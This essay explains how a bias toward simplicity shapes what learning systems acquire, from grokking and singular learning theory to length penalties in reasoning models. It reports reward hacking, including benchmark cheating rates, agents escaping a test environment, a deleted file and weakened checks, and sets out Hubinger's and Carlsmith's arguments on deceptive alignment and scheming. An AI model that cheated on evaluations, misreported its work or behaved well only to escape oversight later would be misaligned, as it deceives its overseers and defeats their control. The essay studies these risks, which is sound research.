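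These findings fit a broader version of the efficiency account, in which some pressure towards economy, usually but not always from weight decay, helps the general circuit replace the memorizing one. Nearly all the evidence comes from small networks that learn tasks with one neat rule. Varma and colleagues expect a language model to contain many circuits, such as those for spelling, grammar and arithmetic, that vary widely in efficiency and learning speed. Its training may therefore have no single moment when memorization gives way to a general rule.

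### Simple solutions that fit less well

In grokking, both methods fit the training data almost perfectly. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory also covers cases where the simpler solution fits less well. It applies to Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights and updates these probabilities as data arrive.

The theory measures a solution's complexity by how much room there is around it. Suppose we count the nearby weight settings whose loss is within ε of the solution's loss. For small ε, the volume of these settings is roughly proportional to:

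ε^λ

The exponent λ is called the local learning coefficient, and a lower value means a simpler solution. For example, suppose a network has two weights, and the loss rises with the square of each weight's distance from its best value. The good settings then form a disc. If ε shrinks by a factor of 100, so does the disc's area, so λ is 1. If the second weight doesn't affect the loss, the good settings form a strip instead. The same change in ε makes the strip only 10 times narrower, so λ is 1/2.

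With n examples, Bayesian learning favours the solution with the lowest value of:

n × loss + λ × ln n

This resembles Marty's formula, except that the penalty for complexity rises slowly with the amount of data. Urdshals and colleagues explain that more data make it worthwhile to describe the weights more precisely, and the extra precision takes about λ × ln n units of information. They also estimated λ for several open Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion weights. Models with higher estimates were generally harder to compress without losing accuracy, so λ seems to reflect a real property of the models at that scale.

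Because n grows faster than ln n, accuracy wins in the end, but this can take a long time. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, show that the simpler solution stays ahead as long as:

n / ln n < (difference in λ) / (difference in loss)

Suppose the simpler solution has a loss 0.01 higher per example and a λ that is 50 lower. The right-hand side is then 5,000, and the simpler solution remains favored until there are about 55,000 examples.

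Ordinary training isn't Bayesian learning, so researchers have to check whether it behaves similarly. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trained to find cheese in a grid. The cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of the runs and could be anywhere in the rest. At first, the agent moved up or left at random. Next, it headed for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese if it could on the way. Finally, it went straight to the cheese. At each change, performance improved sharply and the estimated λ rose, as the theory predicts. Stopping training at the second stage would have produced an agent that went to the corner wherever the cheese was.

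Grokking goes in the other direction, from complex to simple. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) estimated λ in small networks learning modular addition. The estimate rose to a peak and then fell as accuracy on new sums improved. This is consistent with the theory, which favors the less complex of two solutions that fit the training data equally well. However, wider networks ended with higher estimates even though they all learned to generalize, so λ depends on the network as well as on the rule. Cullen and colleagues point out that the theory describes which solution is preferable, not how or when gradient descent reaches it.

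A network can also move from a general rule to memorization. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues describe an experiment by Carroll and others (2025) in which transformers learned to fit straight-line relationships from examples in their input. They first approached a general solution, then moved to a more complex one that memorized the training tasks. This resembles the later switch in Marty's theory, where the most accurate model is no longer the most general.

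### Are human values too complex?

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues argue that the same trade-off could make AI systems unsafe. Developers try to give a system good values by choosing its training data, including examples of desired behaviour and people's ratings of its answers. Even if they do this perfectly, so that the behaviour they want has the lowest possible loss, that behaviour may depend on many exceptions, edge cases and fine moral distinctions. A simpler strategy that agrees with it on most training examples could have a much lower λ, and training might find that strategy and keep it.

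They add that developers often compress models to run them on phones or robots, which gives up some accuracy for simplicity and could make the problem worse. Some undesirable patterns may also be easy to learn because they appear throughout the data. For example, a very capable system might learn that people make worse decisions than it does and begin to sideline them without openly disobeying.

The argument shows how a perfect specification could fail, but not how likely this is. That depends on how much more complex the intended values are than the alternative, and how often the two disagree in training. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues don't estimate either quantity. A model that has read a lot of human writing may already represent moral distinctions in detail, in which case learning to act on them might add little complexity. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues also discuss the objection that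 current trial and error may continue to work. They reply that theory tends to become necessary when engineers push a technology far beyond its normal conditions.

More data would help with this problem, but it could also lead a system to learn the mistakes of the people who rate its answers. If those mistakes are predictable, the most accurate model of the ratings includes them, and by Marty's reasoning, a system with enough data would eventually learn them.

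The trade-off also suggests that rare cases are the hardest to teach. Suppose a shortcut is 500 bits simpler than the intended rule, but the two disagree on one training example in a million, and the shortcut needs 10 extra bits to encode each of those examples. That averages 0.00001 extra bits per training example, so the intended rule gives a shorter total description only after 50 million examples. Developers could reduce this to 50,000 by adding enough of these cases to make them one example in a thousand, but they can only add cases they have thought of.

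## What do AI systems learn when computation is penalised or a trick earns the reward?

Longer RNA strands and Tierra programs were at a disadvantage because they took more time to copy. Developers put some language models under similar pressure during training. Reasoning models write out their working before they answer, and each token (a word or piece of a word) takes computation to produce, so developers often subtract points for long responses. This could remove wasted steps, or it could lead a model to stop working problems out at all.

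### How a length penalty works

Developers train reasoning models with reinforcement learning, which makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward. A typical training step on a maths question goes like this:

1. The model writes several answers to the same question.
2. A program checks each final answer and calculates its reward.
3. Training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely.

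*Think Dense, Not Long* (2026) gives a simple way to include length:

reward = 1 − γL if the answer is correct, and 0 if it is wrong

Here L is the number of tokens and γ is the penalty per token. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) points out that only differences within a group affect training. If every answer in a group is correct, training therefore favours the shorter ones, even when γ is small.

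If γ is too large, guessing earns more than reasoning. Suppose a question has four options and the model can answer it in three ways. Full reasoning takes 1,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time, short reasoning takes 300 tokens and is right 88% of the time, and an immediate guess takes 10 tokens and is right 25% of the time. The average reward for each is the chance of being right multiplied by 1 − γL:

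| Cost per token (γ) | Full reasoning | Short reasoning | Guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| 0.0005 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.001 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| 0.003 | −1.80 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Short reasoning earns the most until γ reaches about 0.0024, when the penalty for 300 tokens takes away nearly three-quarters of the reward. Above that, guessing earns more. If the model could not shorten its reasoning, guessing would earn more once γ passed about 0.0007.

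The collapse into guessing begins with the hardest questions. Suppose the model needs 4,000 tokens of reasoning for another question with four options, and that reasoning gives the right answer 60% of the time. Guessing then has a higher expected reward once γ passes about 0.00015. With γ at 0.0002, the model would get the most reward by reasoning about the first question and guessing at the second. *Think Dense, Not Long* lists a mismatch between penalty and difficulty as one of two flaws in the simple formula, and reports that naively adding a length penalty often makes models perform worse.

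Guessing also earns less when there are more possible answers. If the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, a guess is right only once in a thousand tries on average. Reasoning therefore earns more than guessing unless the penalty for computation takes away almost the entire reward.

### How far does reasoning shrink?

Penalties can remove a lot of text without making answers worse. In *DLER* (2025), NVIDIA researchers used the simplest penalty, which cuts an answer off at a fixed length. Their method shortened answers by more than 70% and was more accurate than every earlier method they tested it against. They argue that the earlier methods lost accuracy because of weaknesses in the training procedure, such as biased estimates of how much better one answer was than the others. If so, penalizing length doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

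*Lightweight Latent Reasoning for Narrative Tasks* (2025) tested a different penalty on Qwen 2.5 7B, an open-weight model, in a yes-or-no task about plot holes in stories. The penalty rose in proportion to the answer's length, reaching 0.5 at the maximum. It balanced accuracy and length surprisingly well, which may be because reasoning can gain more reward than the penalty removes. For example, if reasoning is right 90% of the time and a guess 50%, reasoning gains 0.4 in average reward before the penalty, so it beats an immediate guess if it uses less than 80% of the maximum length. The researchers expect a length penalty to be harder to balance in long-form writing.

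Models differ in how much they shorten their reasoning. *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* used a penalty that was gentler on long answers, so that models could still reason as much as hard questions required. A model with 7 billion weights shortened its answers much more than one with 1.5 billion, and could cut its reasoning by 90% and still reach the correct answer. But according to the paper, accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than a model's ability allows.

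One model did shrink its answers to almost nothing, and without any length penalty. *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning* (2026) compared three ways of rewarding a model that answers questions about sound:

- **Reward for the final answer only.** Answers shrank to near-zero length by the end of training, and the model gave almost no reasoning.
- **Added reward for good reasoning steps.** Answers grew without limit, but accuracy did not improve to match.
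- **Reward for reasoning steps and a penalty for length.** Answer length stayed stable.

The audio model lost reasoning that its reward did not require when only the final answer earned points, but produced too much reasoning when the reasoning itself earned points. This resembles the difference between the shrinking RNA and the bloated programs in genetic programming.

Reasoning often gets shorter without a penalty and without such a collapse. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning often shortens answers while keeping or improving accuracy. Across several models and tests, correct answers also tended to be shorter than wrong ones. One suggested reason is that a model sometimes gets stuck and repeats itself or wanders off the problem. Hard questions may also cause both long answers and mistakes, so the pattern doesn't prove that shortening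 an answer would make it more accurate.

Designers have several ways to keep a length penalty from causing a collapse. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes methods that apply the penalty only to correct answers or turn it off when accuracy drops. Another method limits the bonus for short answers to prevent a "length collapse" early in training. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) compares the length of each correct answer with the average for correct answers to the same question, so a correct 4,000-token answer isn't penalized if that average is 4,000 tokens.

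These results look more like the effect of the runtime penalty on evolved programs than like the loss of most of the Qβ genome. That penalty made the programs stop sooner without changing how often they solved their tasks. The models' score still required correct answers, which a model cannot reliably guess for most questions.

### When the score misses its purpose

Optimization can also favour a degenerate strategy when computation isn't penalised, if a high score is easier to get than the result it was supposed to measure. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of first-hand accounts compiled by Joel Lehman and others, contains many examples from evolutionary computing.

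In one experiment, researchers wanted simulated creatures to evolve ways of moving quickly across the ground, so they selected for speed. Some creatures evolved tall, rigid bodies and fell over, which scored well because a tall body picks up a lot of speed as it falls. In another, evolution was supposed to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. One evolved program always returned an empty list, which passed because an empty list contains nothing out of order.

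Both strategies were much simpler than the behaviour the researchers wanted, and both depended on gaps in what the score measured. If the sorting test had checked that every input number appeared in the output, the empty list would have failed.

AI researchers call this problem reward hacking. NIST, the US government's standards agency, describes it as training that leads models to unintended solutions with a high reward. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) shows that it can also happen without reinforcement learning. In a 2018 study, a network trained to detect pneumonia in X-rays learned to recognize scans from hospitals where pneumonia was more common, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

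Recent cases of reward hacking can involve far more work than falling over or returning an empty list. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. This took many steps and a lot of computation, so a preference for simplicity can't explain it in the way it might explain the empty list.

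Rogero finds that reward hacking has become more sophisticated as models have become more capable, and that models often look for another way to cheat when one is blocked. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation group METR, described models that cheated even though they showed that they knew users did not want it and disavowed cheating when asked.

### How often do current models cheat?

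Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by an AI security company in December 2026, gives agents ordinary tasks and counts the share of runs in which they cheat. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios, which the company keeps private so that they stay out of training data. Faisal reports that the scenarios span 11 environments and that Gray Swan ran each variant five times. The rates include:

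| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

Four models with publicly available weights scored between 16.6% and 44.1%. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

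The test counts tricks that fool a scorer, as well as crossing a boundary or reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one run, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. Some of these cases may reflect carelessness more than a search for an easy reward.

Other tests find cheating in nearly every model. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), studied tasks in which a model has to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system within set rules. Every model tried to break the rules some of the time, for example by searching online for the solution or attacking a system outside the task. AISI used another AI model to find these attempts and treats the resulting rates as minimums because that model may have missed some. AISI uses the word "cheating" without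 assuming that a model intends to deceive.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured how much cheating can inflate a score. The study audited 1,518 runs, covering 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions. With ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks but solved only 26.1% without cheating. All but one model cheated. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating would count as failure, reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. However, four models cheated more when given anti-cheating instructions.

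*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on multi-step tasks with natural opportunities to skip work, such as leaving out a check or inferring the answer from nearby data. Simple changes that made the environments harder to exploit reduced the rate of cheating by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7%, which implies a fall from about 6.5% to 0.8%. Like a better sorting test, these changes removed the reward for the trick, and the models completed just as many tasks as before.

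### What does the spread between models show?

In the Gray Swan results, capable models given the same opportunities used simple tricks at rates as different as 0.8% and 62.8%. Chance is not a plausible explanation for a gap that large, though it may explain some of the smaller differences, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. If optimization inevitably produced such tricks, we would expect the models to use them at similar rates.

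Lack of ability doesn't explain the highest rate, since *Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is built for agents* (Plumb, 2026) reports that this model beat many large frontier models on a coding benchmark. AISI found no clear trend between capability and attempted cheating in its own tests. It concludes that the details of training, including training meant to align a model with human wishes, have a substantial effect.

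Other studies differ on whether more capable models cheat more. Rogero cites two in which they generally did, though OpenAI's GPT models were an exception in one and Anthropic's Claude models in the other. In a third, more capable models cheated less. The studies used different tasks and definitions of cheating, so their results may conflict less than they seem to.

Cheating rates can also differ greatly between releases from the same developer. In Gray Swan's test, Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and the later Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. Google's Gemini 4 models cheated in 8.0% to 19.5% of runs, far less often than Gemini 3.8 Flash. We can't tell from these comparisons which changes in training were responsible.

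This is good evidence against the claim that tricks are inevitable, but it doesn't show that optimization creates little pressure towards them. A model may cheat rarely because its developer closed loopholes during training or penalized cheating. Training strengthens tricks that go undetected, because they raise the reward. Rogero describes a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, that tested the model o3 when its instructions conflicted with what the grading program rewarded. As training progressed, o3 increasingly chose what the program rewarded over its instructions. Changing what training rewards could change whether it favours tricks, just as selection in Tierra began to favour longer programs when Ray changed the size rule.

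The difficulty of the task also matters. Suppose passing a test earns 1 point and failing earns 0. A trick always passes, but reviewers catch 20% of tricks and lower their score to −1, so the trick earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. If a model can solve an easy task honestly 90% of the time, honest work earns 0.9 on average and training favours it. If it can solve a hard task only 10% of the time, honest work earns 0.1 and training favours the trick. Reviewers would need to catch more than 45% of tricks on the hard task for training to favour honest work.

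Thaman's results in *Reward Hacking Benchmark* fit this reasoning. Models that almost never cheated on the standard tasks cheated more on harder versions. Thaman suggests that current training suppresses reward hacking only when models can still solve the task honestly. AISI saw an extreme case when it accidentally gave a model an impossible task, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing system. A low rate of cheating on ordinary tasks may therefore be weak evidence of how a model will behave when it is stuck.

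The same model can also behave very differently in different circumstances, even without a change to its weights. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six frontier models. The agents worked in teams and could see a record of their teammates' submissions. When they were told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was empty. After seeing a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record (70%, compared with 32% of agents who had seen only an empty record).

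Some models may also cheat less because they recognize a test. Keeping the scenarios private, as Gray Swan does, prevents a model from memorizing them, but the model may still detect that a situation looks artificial. Recognizing a test can also help a model cheat. Rogero describes tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 identified which benchmark it was taking and then tried to find and decode the answers, succeeding twice and failing 16 times.

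Records of ordinary use are less open to this problem. Rogero cites the AI research group Transluce, which reviewed real coding sessions for agents that exaggerated their success or weakened checks on their work. Both behaviours were common, and in nearly 2% of the sessions the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences.

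## Which goals would a preference for simplicity select?

Two AI systems can behave identically in training while pursuing different goals. They earn the same reward, so something else must determine which one training produces, and a preference for simplicity is one candidate. Hubinger and colleagues argued in 2019 that this preference could favour systems that search for ways to reach an objective, as well as objectives simpler than the one the designers intended.

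### Why a compact solution might search

Suppose a network receives a map of a maze and has to output a path through it, and training always uses the same long maze. The network could store the route, which takes 1,000 bits if there are 1,000 left-or-right turns. Or it could store a general method for finding paths, which might take only 500 bits and would also work in other mazes. These numbers are invented. Hubinger and colleagues use a similar maze to show how pressure for short descriptions could produce a system that searches, even if training requires only one answer.

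The general method, like the formula for parity, takes more computation than looking up a stored answer. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect penalizing description length to favour systems that search, and penalizing computing time to favour stored rules.

They also expect varied tasks to favour search, and give a simple model of why. It measures optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of behaviours still under consideration. Training has P bits to spend. It spends f(x) of them on building a system that can do x bits of searching whenever it runs, and divides the rest among N situations that each need a different fixed rule. Each situation then gets:

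(P − f(x))/N + x

The system can apply all its searching ability to whatever situation it is in, so the x bits of search aren't divided by N, the number of situations. Suppose training has 10,000 bits, and a system that can do 20 bits of searching uses 5,000 of them. With 100 situations, fixed rules alone provide 100 bits for each, while rules plus search provide 70 (50 from rules and 20 from search). With 1,000 situations, fixed rules alone provide 10 bits for each, and rules plus search provide 25. In this example, search is better once there are more than 250 situations.

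Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model. It leaves out whether gradient descent can reach such a system through small improvements, since a search procedure may be useless until most of its parts are in place. There was a similar obstacle in Avida, a simulation of evolution, where the logic function EQU never appeared unless simpler functions were also rewarded. Some tasks don't need search at all. For example, a few rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly.

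Evolution may also favor compact methods more strongly than training does. Natural selection acts on DNA, which specifies a brain only indirectly, in compressed form. Gradient descent adjusts each weight directly and has no such bottleneck.

### Goals that stand in for the intended one

Training scores only what a system does, so the objective that guides its search may be a proxy, a goal that correlates with the intended one in training but can conflict with it later. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a cleaning robot that aims to get as much dust as possible into its vacuum cleaner. The robot cleans floors well in training, but it may later discover that it can collect dirt faster by vacuuming the soil out of a potted plant.

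Many proxies usually fit the training data, so at least one will probably have a shorter description than the intended goal. Proxies can also save computation. Humans care directly about food, company and avoiding pain, all of which helped our ancestors to reproduce. If people cared only about spreading their genes, a child would have to work out that stubbing a toe might slightly reduce their chances of having children twenty years later. A penalty on computing time makes search less likely, but it could backfire if a system searches anyway, because it favours a proxy that is quick to use.

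Early humans also had no way to learn about DNA from their senses, so an inborn desire to spread it would have required an inborn description of it. Hubinger and colleagues expect the intended goal to need an especially long description when a system's inputs reveal little about that goal. Language models differ because their training data contain a great deal of writing about what people want.

Developers can remove proxies by adding situations in which the proxy and the intended goal lead to different behaviour, such as mazes with blue doors. Hubinger and colleagues warn that this becomes exponentially harder as the intended goal becomes more complex, because the number of simpler goals to rule out grows. About 1,000 descriptions are shorter than 10 bits, and about a billion are shorter than 30. However, a single situation can rule out many goals. A blue door, for example, counts against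 every goal that depends on redness. The number of situations needed may therefore grow much more slowly than the number of goals.

### When does the simpler goal win?

Suppose each extra bit in a goal's description halves the odds that training will produce it. A goal that is 10 bits shorter than another then starts with odds of about 1,000 to 1 in its favour, since 2^10 is 1,024. If the longer goal fits the training data better by 0.001 bits per example, the odds become even after 10/0.001 = 10,000 examples. After 20,000 examples, they are about 1,000 to 1 in favour of the longer goal.

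If the two goals lead to the same behaviour on every training example, the odds stay at 1,000 to 1 however long training lasts. Simplicity therefore matters mainly when goals perform equally well in training. An ordinary proxy will usually lose some reward if training is varied enough. A schemer might not, because it tries to behave as training requires, whatever its own goal is, so arguments about simplicity matter more for scheming than for most other ways a system could learn the wrong goal.

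### The argument that scheming is simple

Hubinger and colleagues call scheming "deceptive alignment" and illustrate it with an agent in a small grid. Its developers want it to go to corner A, but its own goal is to reach corner B as often as possible. The agent runs five times, and training can change it only after the first and second runs. If it goes to B in the first run, training replaces its goal, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in the first two runs, it keeps its goal and can go to B in the last three.

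This strategy makes sense only if the agent's goal extends beyond the current run. The agent also has to know what training rewards and expect that training will eventually stop changing it.

In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger argued that a preference for simplicity would favour schemers. The argument runs as follows:

1. Training is so varied and difficult that a system can perform perfectly only if it fully understands what its developers want.
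2. At least three kinds of system could do this. One has the intended goal built in. Another has a pointer, an internal reference that directs it to pursue whatever its developers want. The third is a schemer, which has some other long-term goal and behaves well in order to pursue it later.
3. All three need roughly the same knowledge of the world and the same planning ability, so their descriptions differ in length mainly because of their goals.
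4. The system with the built-in goal has to specify that goal completely, and the system with the pointer has to specify exactly what it points to. Almost any long-term goal would motivate a schemer, so training can settle on a very simple one.
5. As the intended goal becomes more complex, the other two systems need longer descriptions, but the schemer's goal can stay as short as before.
6. If training prefers the shortest description among systems that perform equally well, it will therefore produce a schemer when the intended goal is complex enough.

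Hubinger's best guess was that training would produce schemers by default, but in the talk he left open how large their advantage is. Developers might overcome a 10-bit advantage with a fairly small change to training, but they might have to redesign the whole process to overcome one of 10,000 bits.

The talk also gives an argument that doesn't depend on simplicity. Early in training, a system's goal may be a rough proxy. Correcting the proxy takes many small changes, and each improves performance less than the last. If the system already understands its training, turning the proxy into a long-term goal could improve performance immediately, because the system would then have a reason to do whatever training rewards. In *Scheming AIs*, Joe Carlsmith questions whether gradient descent could make this change gradually, with each small step increasing the reward.

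Carlsmith agrees that schemers can probably have simpler goals, other things being equal, but notes that the argument has a strange implication. Suppose "maximize hydrogen" were the simplest long-term goal for a system that knows a lot about the world. If only simplicity mattered, a system trained to collect gold coins might end up with that goal, even if hydrogen never came up in training. One could answer that concepts prominent in training become simpler to use as goals. But the intended goal and the reward are also prominent in training, so non-schemers' goals would become simpler too.

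A very strong preference for simplicity could remove the motive for scheming. A schemer often behaves well to stop training from changing its goal, but good behaviour won't protect the goal if training keeps simplifying it anyway.

Carlsmith also doubts that the usual explanation for simplicity bias applies to goals. A preference for simple patterns helps a network predict the world if the world's patterns are simple. Goals have no corresponding truth to match, although a preference for simplicity that developed for prediction might still affect which goals the network learns.

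### What would it cost to point to the intended goal?

The argument assumes that a complex goal takes many more bits to specify than a simple one. Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a system could save by not representing a concept such as honesty. If a network has a trillion parameters and uses at most 1% of them to represent at least 10,000 such concepts, each concept takes about a million parameters. Leaving one out would save about a millionth of the network.

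A schemer can't save even that much, because it also has to understand honesty to behave well in training. Once a system has the concept, it may need only a short pointer to adopt it as a goal. Carlsmith imagines a network with 2^50 concepts, or about 10^15. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own number, so a pointer to a typical concept needs at most about 50 bits. At one parameter per bit, a schemer with a simpler pointer would save at most 50 parameters, or one part in 20 billion of the network.

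Whether 50 bits is a small advantage depends on why simplicity matters. If it matters because it frees parameters for other uses, saving 50 parameters is negligible. But if each extra bit halves the odds, 50 bits favor the schemer by about 10^15 to 1. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training follows such a rule. Experiments on simplicity bias give some support for a similar rule in small networks, but they measured the complexity of whole functions, not of goals inside a system that has already learned a great deal.

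Even a 50-bit advantage would disappear after 50,000 examples if the intended goal performed better by 0.001 bits per example. It could also disappear if scheming required 50 extra bits of machinery, such as a procedure for deciding when to stop behaving well. Carlsmith notes that Hubinger's comparison counts only the goals and leaves out this machinery.

Hubinger anticipates part of this reply in his talk and answers that a correct pointer is hard to specify. A system might learn to do what a certain person says, what the head of the company says, or what a certain computer stores. These pointers agree most of the time, so training has to include situations where each wrong one fails. A duckling that follows the first thing it sees has a similar problem, because the first thing is usually its mother but could be a human. Hubinger argues that a schemer avoids this problem because, while it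 runs, it can work out what training rewards, so it doesn't need the answer stored in its weights.

But a system that wants to do what its developers intend can also work out the details while it runs, so its pointer only has to identify the right thing to find out about. "What my developers intend" might be an ordinary concept for a model that has read a lot about people giving instructions, or the model might need many corrections to separate it from "what my developers will approve of". The simplicity argument is much stronger if the model needs many corrections, and neither Hubinger nor Carlsmith has measured the difference directly.

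### The cost of extra reasoning

A schemer has to work out that good behaviour serves its goal, while a system with the intended goal can start on the task at once. Hubinger accepts that this makes schemers slower. Carlsmith adds that a schemer has to keep checking whether it has a real chance to escape or take power, which may be difficult if developers set traps. If it secretly sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it also has to avoid getting caught.

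Carlsmith uses a rough example to compare the extra computation scheming requires with the parameters a simpler goal saves. Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and can perform up to 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If a schemer needs ten steps to decide to behave well, scheming uses 0.1% of the available computation. The earlier, deliberately generous estimate was that a simpler goal would save at most 0.0001% of the parameters. The first percentage is a thousand times the second, so Carlsmith guesses that the extra reasoning outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

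The two percentages measure different resources, though, and a given share of computation may matter more or less than the same share of parameters. Carlsmith also notes that the network might do some of the reasoning in parallel with useful work, or store the conclusion instead of deriving it each time.

Developers could put scheming at a greater disadvantage by limiting the time a model has to think. Hubinger doubts this would work, because a strong preference for speed seems to make models worse. Among language models trained to translate, the smallest ones that could fit the training data almost perfectly were among the worst on new data, and larger ones did better. Hubinger takes this to mean that real data follow patterns that are simple to describe but not necessarily quick to compute.

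That experiment varied the size of the models and didn't penalize reasoning time directly. The length penalties in recent reasoning models are closer to what developers would use, and some of them greatly shortened answers without making them less accurate. Hubinger suggests that rewarding a model for the shortest reasoning on each input might prevent scheming on easy inputs, but not on hard ones that already require a lot of reasoning. A penalty on written text also wouldn't directly penalize reasoning inside the network.

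Both the simpler goal and the extra reasoning may matter too little to affect the outcome of training. Training doesn't find the best possible network, and Carlsmith thinks differences this small could easily be outweighed by other factors, such as when developers stop training or how much room a model has to write out its reasoning. On this view, neither argument gives much reason to expect or rule out scheming.

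Carlsmith nevertheless puts the chance of scheming at about 25% for a goal-directed system that is somewhat more capable than humans, understands its situation and has gone through standard training on varied, long tasks. This personal estimate depends little on the simplicity argument by itself. It rests more on the possibility that scheming is a good way to gain power, in which case a wide variety of goals would lead to it.

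### Does the number of possible goals matter?

The appeal to a wide variety of goals is a counting argument. *Counting arguments in AI safety* describes the general form: if a space contains many more Xs than Ys, and we have no strong reason to expect a Y, we should expect an X. Here, the Xs are systems whose goals would motivate scheming, and the Ys are systems that behave well for other reasons.

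Belrose and Pope (2024) reject this reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They point out that a similar argument would predict that neural networks can't generalize, because far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both. The experiment with seven binary inputs contradicts that prediction, because trained networks did much better than chance when the target was simple.

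We can't conclude much from the number of goals unless we also know how likely training is to produce each one. Suppose there are a million scheming goals and one intended goal. If training produces each scheming goal with a probability of one in a billion, their combined probability is one in a thousand. The intended goal is as likely as all of them combined if its probability is also one in a thousand.

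This objection defeats any version of the argument that treats all goals as equally likely. It doesn't show that scheming is unlikely, because training might favour schemers for other reasons. According to the simplicity argument, one such reason is that goals with shorter descriptions are more likely. Networks generalize partly because they are biased toward simple functions, so anyone who cites their success at generalizing against the counting argument still has to consider whether the same bias would favour a schemer's simple goal.

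Zhang and others found that image classifiers generalized fairly well even without the usual aids, so the years developers spent finding methods that work can't explain all of networks' success at generalizing. This counts against another possible defense of the counting argument, that networks generalize only because of those years of work and that no one has yet done the same for scheming. Carlsmith keeps a weaker version of the argument, in which the variety of scheming goals is a reason to take the possibility of scheming seriously. He describes this version as a move towards agnosticism about what training will produce.

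### Which motivations would training reinforce?

Mallen and Shlegeris (2025), in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, treat an AI system as a collection of patterns of computation that influence what it does. Reinforcement learning strengthens the patterns that lead to highly rewarded actions. To predict which motivations will survive, we can therefore ask what each one would make the system do, and whether training would reinforce that motivation as a result.

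They apply this to a coding agent whose reward depends on how many tests its code passes and on a score from another model. Suppose one of ten tests accepts only an incorrect answer. An agent that only wants to write correct code will pass nine tests. An agent that wants reward will pass all ten if it recognizes the faulty test. A schemer may do the same, because a high reward helps it keep its influence until it can pursue its own goal. A mixture of narrow motivations, such as desires to pass tests and to please the scoring model, could also earn full reward.

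| Motivation | What the system aims for | Reward when the scoring is flawed | Likely behaviour after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward-seeking | Reward, or something that closely causes it | As high as possible | Probably still does what training would reward |
| Scheming | A long-term goal that continued influence would serve | As high as possible, unless it takes risks for its goal | Tries to gain long-term power |
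| Mixture of narrow motivations | Several things that training rewards in different tasks | As high as possible if the mixture suits the tasks | Depends on the mixture, and may resemble behaviour in training |
| Intended | What the developers want | Lower, because it won't exploit mistakes | What the developers want |

A flawed reward therefore puts the intended motivation at a disadvantage, no matter how simple that motivation is. Developers can reduce this disadvantage by fixing the scoring, or by changing the training instructions to match what the scoring rewards, so that a model can earn full reward while following them.

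When several motivations earn the same reward, Mallen and Shlegeris consider other influences, which they call implicit priors. Simplicity may favour reward-seeking and scheming over a mixture of narrow motivations, because one general motivation could guide behaviour in every task with fewer parameters. A general motivation is also useful in new tasks, where narrow ones may not apply. A counting argument favours scheming over reward-seeking. Speed favours narrow motivations because they require little reasoning. It also favours reward-seeking over scheming.

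A preference for simplicity can also count against schemers. If a schemer does nothing in training except seek reward, the parts of the network that would make it act differently later are never used. Removing them would make the network simpler without lowering its reward, and would leave a system that seeks reward for its own sake. In a related comparison, Carlsmith speculates that if two people stacked bricks for a million years, one who loves stacking bricks might do it better than one who is only waiting to be paid.

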